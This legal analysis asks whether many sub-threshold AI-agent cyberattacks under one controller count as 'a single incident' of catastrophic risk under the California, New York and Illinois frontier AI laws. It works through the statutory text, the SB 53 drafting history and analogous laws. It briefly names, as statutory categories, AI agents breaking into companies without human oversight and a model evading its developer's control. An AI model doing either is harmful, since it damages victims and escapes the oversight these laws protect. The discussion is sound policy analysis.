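# Distributed AI attack campaigns and the single-incident test in catastrophic-risk statutes

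## What the statutes require and what a distributed campaign is

Suppose an extortion group uses AI agents (programs in which an AI model plans and carries out a task by itself) to break into forty companies over three months. Each break-in costs the victim about $30 million in wiped systems, stolen data and ransom, for a total of about $1.2 billion.

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, and all three laws center on the term "catastrophic risk". The term covers harm only if more than 50 people are killed or seriously injured, or if damage to or loss of property exceeds $1 billion. The harm must also arise "from a single incident". Together, the forty break-ins exceed the property threshold by $200 million, but each one alone reaches only 3 percent of it, so whether they meet the threshold depends on whether they count as a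 single incident.

A *distributed campaign* is a set of many attacks under one plan or one controller, each below the statutory threshold and together above it. The term is descriptive and appears in none of the three acts. The example would not be a distributed campaign if one of the break-ins had done $1.1 billion of damage, because that break-in would meet the threshold alone. Nor would it be one if forty unconnected gangs had each robbed one company with the help of the same model, because the losses would be just as large but no plan or controller would connect them. The controller can be a person, an organisation or, in principle, an AI system that is no longer under anyone's control.

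### The shared definition

California legislated first. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2024, and the legislature passed a narrower one, SB 53, the following year. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a September hearing analysis, describes the bill as "very light-touch" and centred on transparency. The law took effect in January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) in December 2025. In March 2026 she signed an amendment that brought it much closer to California's law, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The New York and Illinois laws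 both take effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois, California and New York define catastrophic risk in nearly identical words. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, defines it as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a company's "development, storage, use, or deployment of a frontier model" would "materially contribute" to harm above the threshold. The harm must arise from "a single incident involving a frontier model" that is doing one of three listed things. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the California law, has the same language, as does the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

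That sentence and the short list of exclusions after it contain six tests: foreseeable and material risk, material contribution, the threshold, a single incident, a conduct category, and no exclusion. A campaign has to pass all six, so even if a court accepts that forty break-ins are one incident, the campaign may still fail another test. The extortion group's campaign could fail several.

A risk must be "foreseeable", which excludes harms nobody could have anticipated, and "material", which excludes remote ones. None of the acts attaches a probability to either word, so a developer has to decide how likely a harm must be before it counts.

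The material contribution requirement ties the harm to the model. If the group's agents carried out all forty break-ins, the model clearly contributed to all the damage. If they carried out ten and human hackers did the rest with ordinary tools, the model contributed directly to $300 million of the damage. A lawyer could argue that the model contributed to the whole because it chose the targets or wrote the tools for the other thirty. That argument might well succeed, but it depends on the facts of the campaign, and grouping the attacks together doesn't establish those facts.

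The thresholds for people and dollars are alternatives and can't be combined, so an incident that seriously injures 40 people and destroys $900 million of property meets neither. Deaths and serious injuries are counted together, and the total must reach 51. Property can be "tangible or intangible", so it includes data as well as buildings, but a fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count in any of the three states. It is less clear whether revenue lost while a company's systems are down counts, since lost sales are not obviously damage to property. If $10 million of each victim's $30 million loss in the example were lost sales, and those didn't count, the campaign's total would be $800 million, which is below the threshold even if the campaign is treated as a single incident.

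None of the acts defines "incident" or "single incident". The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a print of the same amendment, authorises a new office in the Department of Financial Services to make rules that implement the act, which gives the office a general power to fill such gaps. The California and Illinois laws grant no rule-making power that broad.

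The conduct categories describe what the model must be doing in the incident. It may be giving "expert-level assistance" to someone who is making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It may be acting "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is either a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it may be evading the control of its developer or its user. The oversight clause is the most likely to exclude a cyber campaign. If a member of the group reviews each break-in and approves the next step, a human is meaningfully supervising the model, and the campaign falls outside that category whether the break-ins count as one incident or several. The weapons category has no such condition, so a model that helps a closely involved human make a pathogen is still within the definition.

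Wiley Rein summarizes the control category as requiring that the evasion show "materially increased catastrophic risk". In the acts, that phrase appears in the definition of one kind of reportable incident. The control category has no such qualifier, so it is wider than the firm's summary suggests.

The definition has three exclusions. The first is risk from information that a model provides if substantially the same information is publicly accessible from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data). The second is the lawful activity of the federal government. The third is harm from a model combined with other software where the model did not materially contribute to the harm, which restates the contribution test as an exclusion. The public-information exclusion matters mostly for weapons, where the dispute is usually over information the model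 provided. It would do little to protect a developer whose agents had themselves broken into forty networks.

### Who is covered and which duties depend on the definition

The acts impose duties on the companies that train the models. The extortion group has no obligations under them, and its members would face ordinary criminal law whether their attacks counted as one incident or forty.

A model is a "frontier model" if its developer used more than 10^26 computing operations to train it, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year is a large frontier developer and has most of the duties. A campaign that runs entirely on smaller models is outside the definition, even if it kills thousands.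 New York's act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that California's law has no express limit of that kind.

Five sets of duties depend on what counts as catastrophic risk.

The largest requirement is the safety framework. A large frontier developer has to write, publish and follow a document explaining how it will "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", including how it decides that a model's abilities could pose such a risk and what it does if they could. The framework does not have to cover dangers outside the statutory definition of catastrophic risk.

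When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments it made under the framework. Every three months, unless it arranges another schedule, it must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models.

All frontier developers, large or small, must report "critical safety incidents" to a state office. The acts list four kinds, one of which is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized.

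Whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess or handle the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer may not retaliate against them for reporting a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public that results from a catastrophic risk. California's version, in its Labor Code, repeats the definition of catastrophic risk with "foundation model" in place of "frontier model". An employee of a frontier developer in California can therefore report dangers from the company's smaller models, which the rest of the law does not cover. New York's act has no whistleblower section.

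The ban on false statements forbids a frontier developer to mislead the public or the state about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A false reassurance about a danger outside the definition of catastrophic risk would not breach the ban, though it might breach other law.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | since January 2026 | from 1 January 2027 | from 1 January 2028 |
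| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower section | yes | no | yes |
| Yearly outside audit | no | no | from 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company that could owe it. A smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law, but the penalty clause doesn't cover it in any of the three states. New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a disclosure statement naming their owners and contacts, a duty unrelated to catastrophic risk.

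No state forbids a company to release a model that poses a catastrophic risk, and the California committee said explicitly that SB 53 sets no particular standards for what developers disclose. The reading of "single incident" therefore affects whether a company has to write about a model's ability to run distributed campaigns, whether it has to report the damage, and whether the act protects an employee who warns about that ability, but not whether the model may go on sale. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a de facto national standard, because the large developers operate in all three states and nationwide. If so, a settled reading in one state would probably shape the documents companies publish everywhere, although a California court's reading would not bind a court in Illinois.

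### A forecast before harm and a count after it

Developers, and eventually courts, apply the same definition at two different times.

Before anything has gone wrong, the definition works as a forecast. The framework, the published assessments and the summaries of internal risk all cover what a model could foreseeably do, and a risk is catastrophic if even one scenario the developer can reasonably imagine meets every part of the definition. This makes the single-incident test somewhat less important. Agents that can break into forty companies one at a time may also be able to break into one supplier whose software all forty run, and that one intrusion could do more than $1 billion of damage. The developer would then have to assess the agents' hacking ability because of the supplier scenario, and its safeguards might well stop the distributed campaign too. The reading of "incident" decides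 the forecast only where an ability could do damage through many small acts but not plausibly through one large one.

After an attack, applying the definition means adding up the actual harm, and the other scenarios no longer matter. The incident report depends on whether this campaign, with these victims, was a catastrophic risk that materialized. On the narrow reading, which treats an incident as one event bounded in time and place or target, the extortion group never crosses the threshold. On the broad reading, in which one coordinated operation can be one incident, it crosses the threshold with the thirty-fourth break-in, which raises the total damage from $990 million to $1.02 billion. If the attacks come at an even pace, the developer may then have a critical safety incident about eleven weeks after the first attack.

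The deadlines depend on what the developer knows. California's 15 days run from the discovery of the incident. New York's 72 hours run either from a determination that an incident has occurred or from when the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test. For a distributed campaign, that belief has to cover the connection between the attacks as well as the damage. A developer that sees forty suspicious accounts and hears about forty victims separately might not connect them for months. Its lawyers would also have to settle privately on a reading of "single incident" before they could say that the deadline had started to run. The report has to give "the reasons the incident qualifies", so a company that files one would be committing itself to a theory of what the incident was. Members of the public can also report incidents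 to the state offices, which gives victims some way to raise a campaign that the developer has decided to treat as forty separate incidents.

A whistleblowing employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, but need not prove that the harm would have met the definition. If the danger comes only from a distributed campaign, protection under that clause depends on whether it is reasonable to read the definition broadly enough to cover such campaigns.

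### Federal proposals

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has shared a private draft bill with members of Congress that uses the same figures. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), dated 5 November, describes the bill's trigger as a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Baker Botts mentions no single-incident condition. The threshold would matter more in this bill than it does in the state laws, because it would determine whether the Department of Commerce could ask a federal judge to halt a model. The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure and incident reporting.

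Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of 7 October 2026 is organized by kind of harm, including AI-enabled cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats and loss of human control, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. MeriTalk's article gives no casualty figure, dollar figure or count of incidents. After the November elections, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) found bipartisan support for mandatory rules on frontier models but called the scope and timing of any law uncertain. On 1 December, Lau, Frame and colleagues wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that the shape of the federal effort was still unclear and that the states might move faster.

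A federal definition could change the state duties without repealing them. All three acts let the state designate a federal standard for incident reporting if it is substantially equivalent or stricter, and a developer that meets the designated standard also satisfies the state's reporting duty. Illinois also requires the federal standard to include independent audits. If Congress kept the 50-person and $1 billion figures but dropped the words "single incident", a developer that chose the federal route would have to add up the harm from the forty break-ins.

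## What "a single incident" means in the text and its drafting history

California's act defines twelve terms but not "incident". AGORA's copy of the enacted text defines "critical safety incident", but only by listing the four kinds of event a developer must report. The New York and Illinois acts do not define "incident" either. A court deciding whether forty break-ins are a single incident would start with the ordinary meaning of "a single incident", then look at how the rest of the act uses "incident". It would turn to the drafting record if those steps left real doubt.

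### The two readings against the words

On the narrow reading (one event) the extortion group causes forty incidents, and on the broad reading (one coordinated operation) it causes one.

Ordinary speech favours the narrow reading. If one crew burgled forty houses over three months, a police officer might call it a spree or a string of incidents, but hardly a single incident. The word "single" also rules out an argument from the general rule of interpretation, which all three states have, that a word in the singular also covers the plural. Under that rule, a definition that said only "an incident" might have covered harm from several.

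Computer-security staff use "incident" more loosely, often opening one incident file for an intruder who moves through a company's systems for months. A lawyer for the state could argue that legislators writing about cyberattacks had this usage in mind. But it mostly concerns a single victim, so it is a weak guide to attacks on forty.

Other provisions of California's act give some support to each reading. A developer's report must include "the date of the critical safety incident", which suits a single event better than a three-month operation, and the cyber category covers conduct that is "a cyberattack", also in the singular. But the weapons category covers help with the "creation or release" of a weapon, and creating a pathogen can take months. A model that evades its developer's control may also stay out of control for months. Incidents of either kind must therefore be able to last a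 while, so the narrow reading fails if it confines an incident to a moment. The reporting section also covers an incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models" and lets a developer amend its report as it learns more. Both provisions suit an incident that unfolds in stages or involves several systems, but neither shows that attacks on separate victims can belong to one incident.

Judges try to give every word of a statute some effect. If the broad reading counted all harm done with the same model as one incident, "single" would add nothing, because the definition already requires a frontier model. The word does have an effect if the attacks must share a common plan or controller. The forty unconnected gangs described earlier would then cause forty incidents, while the extortion group's attacks would count as one. But this reading introduces a second undefined concept, because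 nobody who drafted the act wrote down how closely the attacks must be coordinated.

The narrow reading also leaves the boundary of an incident unclear. If an agent breaks into one software supplier and uses that access to wipe the systems of forty customers, that must be one incident on any sensible reading, even though the damage falls on forty companies in forty places. If the agent instead sends the same destructive command to forty separately compromised networks within a minute, the number of incidents depends on whether an incident is defined by the moment, the command or the target, and the act contains no rule for choosing.

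General approaches to interpretation don't settle what the phrase means. A developer facing a penalty would ask the court to resolve ambiguous words in its favour. The state would cite *People ex rel. Lungren v. Superior Court* (1996), in which the California Supreme Court held that civil laws protecting the public should generally be interpreted broadly.

### Deaths as well as damage

The definition gives a casualty threshold and a property threshold, and puts the single-incident phrase at the end, after "damage to, or loss of, property". If the phrase limits only the property threshold, a campaign that kills 51 people in 51 separate attacks meets the casualty threshold whether or not the attacks count as a single incident.

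That result is supported by the last-antecedent rule, which courts use to read a qualifying phrase as applying only to the words just before it and not to earlier items in a list. The California Supreme Court applied the rule in *White v. County of Sacramento* (1982). The statute there protected police officers against "punitive action", which it defined with a list running from dismissal and demotion to "transfer for purposes of punishment". The court held that "for purposes of punishment" modified only "transfer", so a demotion counted as punitive whatever its purpose. It added that a comma before a qualifying phrase can indicate that the phrase applies to the whole list. The AI definition has no comma before "arising from a single incident", so under a mechanical application of *White* the single-incident requirement would not apply to the casualty threshold.

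But that application would also detach the three conduct categories from the casualty threshold, because they belong to the same phrase, which requires an incident "involving a frontier model doing any of the following". A developer would then have to plan for any foreseeable way its model might contribute to 51 deaths, including wrong medical answers given to thousands of separate patients. The weapons category would matter only when a weapon destroyed more than $1 billion of property, which would be odd for a list that begins with chemical and biological weapons. California courts recognise an exception, described by the state Supreme Court in *People v. Corey* (1978), for a closing phrase that applies as naturally to the earlier items as to the last one. This phrase fits the exception, since deaths arise from incidents just as property damage does.

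People who worked with the bill also read it that way. In its September 2025 analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the casualty and property thresholds separately, then wrote that "such harm must arise from a single incident". Anthropic's letter of support, which the committee printed, described catastrophic risks as those that could contribute to "a mass casualty incident or substantial monetary damages". Law firms' summaries of the enacted version differ. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts "in a single incident" at the end of the sentence, after a comma, where it covers both thresholds. Mayer Brown (2025) labels the thresholds (a) and (b) and leaves the phrase attached to (b), which preserves the ambiguity.

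The single-incident requirement almost certainly applies to both thresholds. A campaign of 51 separate killings therefore faces the same obstacle as the forty break-ins. The argument from the conduct categories applies equally well to the New York and Illinois texts, which have the same structure.

### The model's conduct and the harm that follows

The harm must *arise from* the incident, so the incident can't simply be the harm. The incident must also *involve* a model doing one of the listed things. It is therefore an occurrence that includes the model's conduct and results in the deaths or losses. The committee's September paraphrase, "a single incident in which a frontier model does" one of those things, fits this reading.

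The narrow reading limits how many causes a lawyer can add together but not where or when victims are harmed, so scattered harm can still count as one incident. A pathogen released once in an airport may kill people in twenty countries over half a year, and all those deaths arise from one release.

Deciding which part of the occurrence to count is harder when the model acts once and a human acts several times. Suppose a model gives a person expert help in making a pathogen, and the person releases it in three cities in three separate months, seriously injuring 20 people each time. Counting by the model's conduct gives one incident with 60 casualties, while counting by releases gives three incidents with 20 each, all below the threshold. The words "providing expert-level assistance in the creation or release" allow the first count, because the conduct they list is the assistance.

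Counting by conduct does less to make the extortion group's attacks a single incident. In the cyber category, the listed conduct is the cyberattack itself, and the group carried out forty. The group's lawyer would say that only a motive unites them. A prosecutor might reply that "engaging in conduct" can describe one long run of activity, an argument that gets stronger as the human role shrinks. If a person gives one agent one instruction and the agent attacks forty companies without further direction, the model's conduct looks much more like one continuous act than if the group starts forty separate sessions.

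The reporting section uses "incident" differently. One of its four kinds of critical safety incident is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", so there the incident is the harm itself. That weakens the narrow reading's argument from the required date, because that date may be only the date of the harm. A single event can also count as an incident twice, once as the cause that the definition of catastrophic risk requires and once as the result that the developer must report.

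### How the wording changed

California's legislators had considered series of attacks before, in SB 1047, the broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill set its financial threshold at $500 million. Its earlier drafts counted damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in one incident or "multiple related incidents", and the final text covered a cyberattack or a "series of cyberattacks" on such infrastructure. In both versions, only the cyber category included language about multiple attacks.

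An earlier version of SB 53, dated 8 July 2025, was broader. It required the harm to arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct involving a dangerous capability" (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). "Course of conduct" is a legal term for a series of related acts treated as a unit, and this version applied the wording to all of the harms in the bill. The forty break-ins would easily have qualified as a scheme or a course of conduct. They would also have met the conduct requirement more easily, because one of the dangerous capabilities was the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", with no condition about human oversight.

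The casualty threshold was then more than 100 people. By 21 August it was more than 50, according to the definition quoted in a letter from the Business Software Alliance (2025), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), a legislative tracking page, lists only one amendment between those dates, on 17 July, so the threshold fell then. That amendment kept the phrase about schemes and courses of conduct.

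The Assembly amended the bill on 2 September and again on 5 September. The 5 September version no longer contained the words "scheme, or course of conduct", and its definition required "a single incident involving a frontier model doing any of the following". The committee approved that version on 11 September, the Assembly passed it the next day, and the Senate agreed on 13 September, eight days after the last amendment.

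New York, by contrast, added the single-incident requirement by amendment. The RAISE Act that its legislature passed in 2025 used a different central term, "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. That definition listed causes but did not mention an incident. The 2026 amendment replaced it with California's definition. Illinois's act has contained the requirement since the governor signed it.

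| Text | People killed or seriously injured | How the definition treats several attacks |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final version, 2024 | "mass casualties" | "series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure |
| SB 53, 8 July 2025 | more than 100 | "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" |
| SB 53, August 2025 | more than 50 | "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" |
| SB 53, 5 September 2025 and as enacted | more than 50 | "single incident" |
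| New York, original act, 2025 | 100 or more | no incident wording |
| New York, as amended in 2026 | more than 50 | "single incident" |
| Illinois, 2026 | more than 50 | "single incident" |

### How much the deletion proves

This history makes the case for the narrow reading much stronger. In July the drafters listed an incident, a scheme and a course of conduct as alternatives. If "incident" had covered a coordinated scheme, the other two terms would have added nothing. The drafters then removed the two terms that described campaigns and kept the one that most naturally describes an event. In *Rich v. State Board of Optometry* (1965), a California appeal court treated the legislature's rejection of a provision in an earlier draft as highly persuasive evidence that the final act does not include it. Under California's Code of Civil Procedure, judges also may not insert into a statute what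 the legislature has left out, and the broad reading comes close to reinserting "scheme".

The surrounding edits also narrowed the bill. "Assist in a cyberattack" was removed, and conduct with "limited human intervention" became conduct with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". In its September analysis, the committee explains that the bill "has since been narrowed" to address opposition concerns and lists thirteen changes, including a higher revenue cutoff for large developers, a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and the removal of independent audits. The deletion at issue was part of that package, so it was probably meant to narrow the bill's reach too.

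Still, nobody explained this deletion in the record. The committee's only description of the changes to the definitions is "narrowing and refining various definitions", and its one example is the merger of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk". That merger may have led the drafters to trim the list without meaning to narrow it. They had to rewrite the sentence anyway, because its old ending referred to a dangerous capability, which no longer had its own definition. This explanation is possible but weak, since "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct involving a frontier model doing any of the following" would have been grammatical. A better explanation is that a drafter thought "incident" was wide enough to cover a scheme and cut the rest as surplus. But that would have been a needless risk for a drafter who wanted the bill to keep covering campaigns.

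The analysis's comment section still describes property loss as "damage to rights in money or property", a phrase from the July version, alongside the new list of conduct. The staff apparently updated an old paragraph in a few days, so the paragraph is a poor basis for fine distinctions. Its "such harm" sentence is still useful evidence that readers took the incident requirement to cover deaths.

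The hearing of 11 September adds little. In the transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, summarised the floor amendments for the committee. Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, attributed the last round to negotiations with the governor's administration and with stakeholders. Neither mentioned the deleted words, and no legislator asked about them. When a member asked Wiener what the worst scenarios were, his examples included "cyber crimes that affect a huge number of people and create huge damages". That description covers both a forty-company extortion campaign and a single attack on a bank network. The remark wasn't about the definition, and courts usually give one legislator's remark little weight as evidence of the whole legislature's intent.

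Courts have also been cautious about drawing conclusions from unexplained changes to a bill. In *Mead Corp. v. Tilley* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to treat the unexplained removal of one word from a bill as decisive. In *Dyna-Med v. Fair Employment and Housing Commission* (1987), the California Supreme Court wrote that unpassed bills have little value as evidence of legislative intent. Neither case matches SB 53 closely, because *Mead* concerned a federal statute and *Dyna-Med* concerned bills that failed, while SB 53 passed after its sponsors changed the words. But a lawyer for the state could use both cases to argue that a court shouldn't infer a large exclusion from five missing words that no committee discussed.

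On balance, the deletion makes the narrow reading the more likely one in California. The deleted terms had a settled legal use and described exactly the kind of operation in dispute, and the rest of the package also narrowed the bill. The evidence for what the drafters removed is much stronger than the evidence for why, so a judge who found the narrow reading unreasonable on particular facts could still avoid it.

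### What the industry objected to

Trade groups repeatedly criticised the definition, but their letters don't support crediting them with the deletion of "scheme, or course of conduct". The Business Software Alliance called both "catastrophic risk" and "dangerous capability" vague and wrote that together they gave developers no measurable threshold. It quoted the incident phrase in full but criticised other words: "assist in" a cyberattack, "evade" control, and "materially contribute", which it thought might be indeterminable. Two weeks later "assist in" was gone, while "materially contribute" and the language about evasion stayed. The alliance or its members may have asked for the deletion elsewhere, but the letter contains no such request.

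A floor analysis of the 2 September version (California Legislature, 2025) includes an objection from the Chamber of Progress, another technology trade group, that the definition "remains vague and overreaching". The group objected specifically to the coverage of risks "materially likely" to cause harm. Those words do not appear in the July definition, so the group may have been responding to an older draft, and its objection is not evidence for either reading of the incident phrase. The California Chamber of Commerce and two allied groups, writing about the 5 September version, objected that the whistleblower standard used inherently subjective terms and needed a bright line. A developer could quote that letter in favour of the narrow reading, since it's easier to count events than to judge how well someone coordinated them. But the California Chamber was still asking for changes after the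 deletion, so the new wording had not given it the clarity it wanted.

The enacted law leaves open one other question the alliance raised. Harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" is reportable, but the law does not specify whether that harm must exceed the threshold or can be smaller. If smaller harm counted, a developer might have to report a single $30 million break-in by agents that could foreseeably have done $1 billion of damage in one attack, and the aggregation problem would matter much less. This reading is somewhat plausible, but it stretches the word "materialization", because a risk of more than 50 deaths has not obviously materialized when two people have died.

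### New York and Illinois

The California deletion is weaker evidence in the other two states, whose legislatures never voted on the July wording. A New York or Illinois judge could reason that a state that copies a law also accepts the meaning it had in the original state. But courts usually apply that idea to interpretations by the original state's courts, and California's law had been in force for no more than three months when Governor Hochul signed the New York amendment. The judge would also have to assume that New York or Illinois legislators knew about a deletion made in California at least six months earlier.

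New York's legislature replaced a definition that did not mention an incident with one that requires a single incident. Courts generally presume that an amendment is meant to change something, which is a good argument against ignoring the phrase. This presumption is much less help in choosing between the readings, because even the broad reading would change the original act by excluding harm from unconnected attacks. The amendment also changed most of the act to match California's, so legislators may have adopted the phrase for the sake of uniformity, with no particular view on campaigns. If so, a New York court might follow whatever California's courts decide.

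The arguments for both readings are weakest in Illinois. Its legislature adopted the words after California and New York had both enacted them, and a court there would probably rely on ordinary meaning, with the other states' history as background. Ordinary meaning favours the narrow reading, but only modestly without the deletion.

### Who could settle the meaning

A court could decide what "a single incident" means, but only in the right lawsuit. In California, only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, so the question would reach a judge if a large developer failed to report a campaign and the Attorney General treated that failure as a violation. An employee claiming retaliation might also raise it, but the judge could find the employee's belief reasonable without deciding what the phrase means.

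California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, has much less power over the definition because its rule-making power concerns equivalent federal reporting rules. The office must review developers' reports and the reasons given in them, so it will see how companies interpret the phrase if any of them report a campaign. The public mostly won't see this, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law and the office's annual summaries must be anonymized and aggregated. A working interpretation could develop in those files for years before a court or an outside lawyer could dispute it.

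The act also requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. It does not instruct the department to review "catastrophic risk". Earlier drafts let the Attorney General update only the definition of a large developer by regulation, and the September amendments removed that power.

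New York is the only state where an agency could act before an attack. The new office in its Department of Financial Services could publish a rule on when related attacks count as one incident, perhaps based on a common controller, shared tools or a time window. If a developer challenged a broad rule in court, the office would have to defend it against the plain meaning of "single". New York judges generally defer less to an agency on what a statute means than on technical matters within its expertise. A rule about which facts show that attacks form one operation would therefore be easier to defend than a rule treating any series of attacks by one group as a single incident.

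The simplest solution is for legislatures to amend their statutes. California could restore the five words it removed, which would bring the forty break-ins over the property threshold without changing any of the numbers. But an amendment in one state would not bind the others, and it could make the broad reading harder to defend in those states. A company's lawyers in New York or Illinois would point out that California had needed extra words to reach a campaign, and that their own state had not added them.

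## How other laws decide whether related attacks count as one

A court that finds "single incident" unclear can look at how laws on other subjects use the same or similar words. These laws are weaker evidence than an act's own text and history, because a word can mean different things in different fields. But they don't depend on what happened in Sacramento in September 2025, so they are as relevant to the New York and Illinois acts as to California's.

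The closest comparisons outside AI law are the federal definition of mass killings, the loss test in the federal computer-crime statute, the disclosure rule for cyberattacks on public companies, and an EU regulation on repeated security incidents. All four are older than the AI acts.

### Killings in a single incident

The *Investigative Assistance for Violent Crimes Act of 2012* (2013) defined "mass killings" as "3 or more killings in a single incident". Like the casualty test in the AI acts, this definition sets a minimum number of victims and requires that one incident connect them. It appears in section 530C of title 28 of the U.S. Code and in a provision for the Department of Homeland Security. Neither provision defines "incident".

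Criminologists have mostly defined mass murder as the killing of four or more people in a single event, and they use the term spree murder for killings with gaps between them. According to Open Oregon's textbook chapter *Mass Murder*, a spree can last up to 30 days, and the Beltway snipers are an example. They killed ten people around Washington, one at a time, over three weeks in October 2002. Most people would call that a series of shootings, not a mass killing, although the same two men carried out all of it.

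Title 28 also has a definition that fits the snipers. Section 540B, which Congress added in 1998, lets the FBI investigate "serial killings", meaning three or more killings whose common characteristics suggest the same killer or killers. Congress thus distinguishes killings connected by an incident from killings connected by who committed them. This distinction is the best evidence in federal law for the narrow reading, because the two definitions would largely overlap if "a single incident" already covered everything one killer did under one plan.

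A single incident can involve more than one place. *Examining differences between mass, multiple, and single-victim homicides to inform prevention*, a study of US deaths from 2003 to 2017, classified 16 of about 140 mass homicides as having more than one location. Someone who kills his family at home and then drives to his workplace to kill others fits that description. Continuity probably matters more than place. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FBI's definition of an active-shooter incident requires that it be ongoing, so that a police response could affect the outcome.

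The mass-killing definition determines when federal agents may help a state or local force that asks. The Attorney General may also help with any shooting in a place of public use, however many people died, so courts have had little reason to decide where an incident ends.

### Losses from a related course of conduct

Section 1030 of title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to damage a computer without authorization. For a first offender who causes the damage intentionally or recklessly, the crime is a felony only if it leads to one of several listed harms. The most general is a loss of at least $5,000 "to 1 or more persons during any 1-year period". When the federal government brings the case, it can also count toward the $5,000 any losses at other computers that result from "a related course of conduct".

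Congress added that clause in 2001, and the Justice Department's *Field Guidance on New Authorities* explains why with an example. A hacker breaks into five computers on a network on ten different dates and causes $1,000 of loss to each computer each time. Under the old wording, a court might have refused to combine those losses, and the hacker would then have committed no federal crime. The amendment lets prosecutors combine them. The statute doesn't define "related", but the guidance describes the change as covering a hacker's "entire course of conduct", which suggests that the common actor matters most.

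A company that sues a hacker can't use the clause, but it can add up its own losses over a year. In *Creative Computing v. Getloaded.com* (2004), a competitor that had repeatedly broken into a website argued that the owner had to prove $5,000 of loss from a single intrusion, as some trial courts had required. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, rejected the argument. It noted that a hacker could otherwise escape the statute through "thousands of $4,999" intrusions, and that multiple intrusions can cause a single impairment.

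This case supports the broad reading less than it first appears to. The computer-crime statute had a one-year period and used the word "aggregating", and the court emphasised that the loss test had no "single act" requirement, whereas the AI acts do have a requirement of that kind. The court's "single impairment" was also the result of many intrusions, while in the AI acts the single incident causes the harm.

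The worry about evasion doesn't apply well to the AI acts either. A hacker might avoid a felony charge by keeping each intrusion below $5,000, but the extortion group has no duties under those acts, so it gains nothing by keeping each break-in below $1 billion.

Damage to ten or more protected computers within a year is also enough for a felony under the statute, regardless of the dollar amount, and nearly any computer connected to the internet is protected. The statute's definition of loss includes revenue lost because of an interruption of service, but the AI acts leave it unclear whether such revenue counts.

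### A series of related occurrences

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident if it is material, meaning roughly that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Its regulation, *§ 229.106 (Item 106) Cybersecurity* (eCFR), defines an incident as "an unauthorized occurrence, or a series of related unauthorized occurrences" that endangers a company's systems or the information on them.

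The SEC first proposed a wider rule, which would have required companies to disclose small, unreported incidents once they became material in total, even if the incidents were unrelated (SEC, 2023). Many commenters objected that companies see too many minor events to track them all. Some asked the SEC to limit the duty to related incidents and proposed tests for relatedness, such as whether the incidents involved the same malicious actor, the same vulnerability, or attacks on the same systems within a set period. Others wanted companies to look back no more than one or two years.

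The SEC dropped the wider proposal and added a related series to its definition. It adopted none of the proposed tests, but gave two examples of a related series. In one, the same attacker makes many small, continuous attacks on a company that are "related in time and form" and material together. In the other, several attackers exploit the same vulnerability and together impede the company's business.

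The example with several attackers goes further than the broad reading of the AI acts, which requires a common plan or controller. Under the SEC's rule, attacks by forty unconnected gangs on one company through the same flaw could count as one incident, because the flaw and the victim would connect them.

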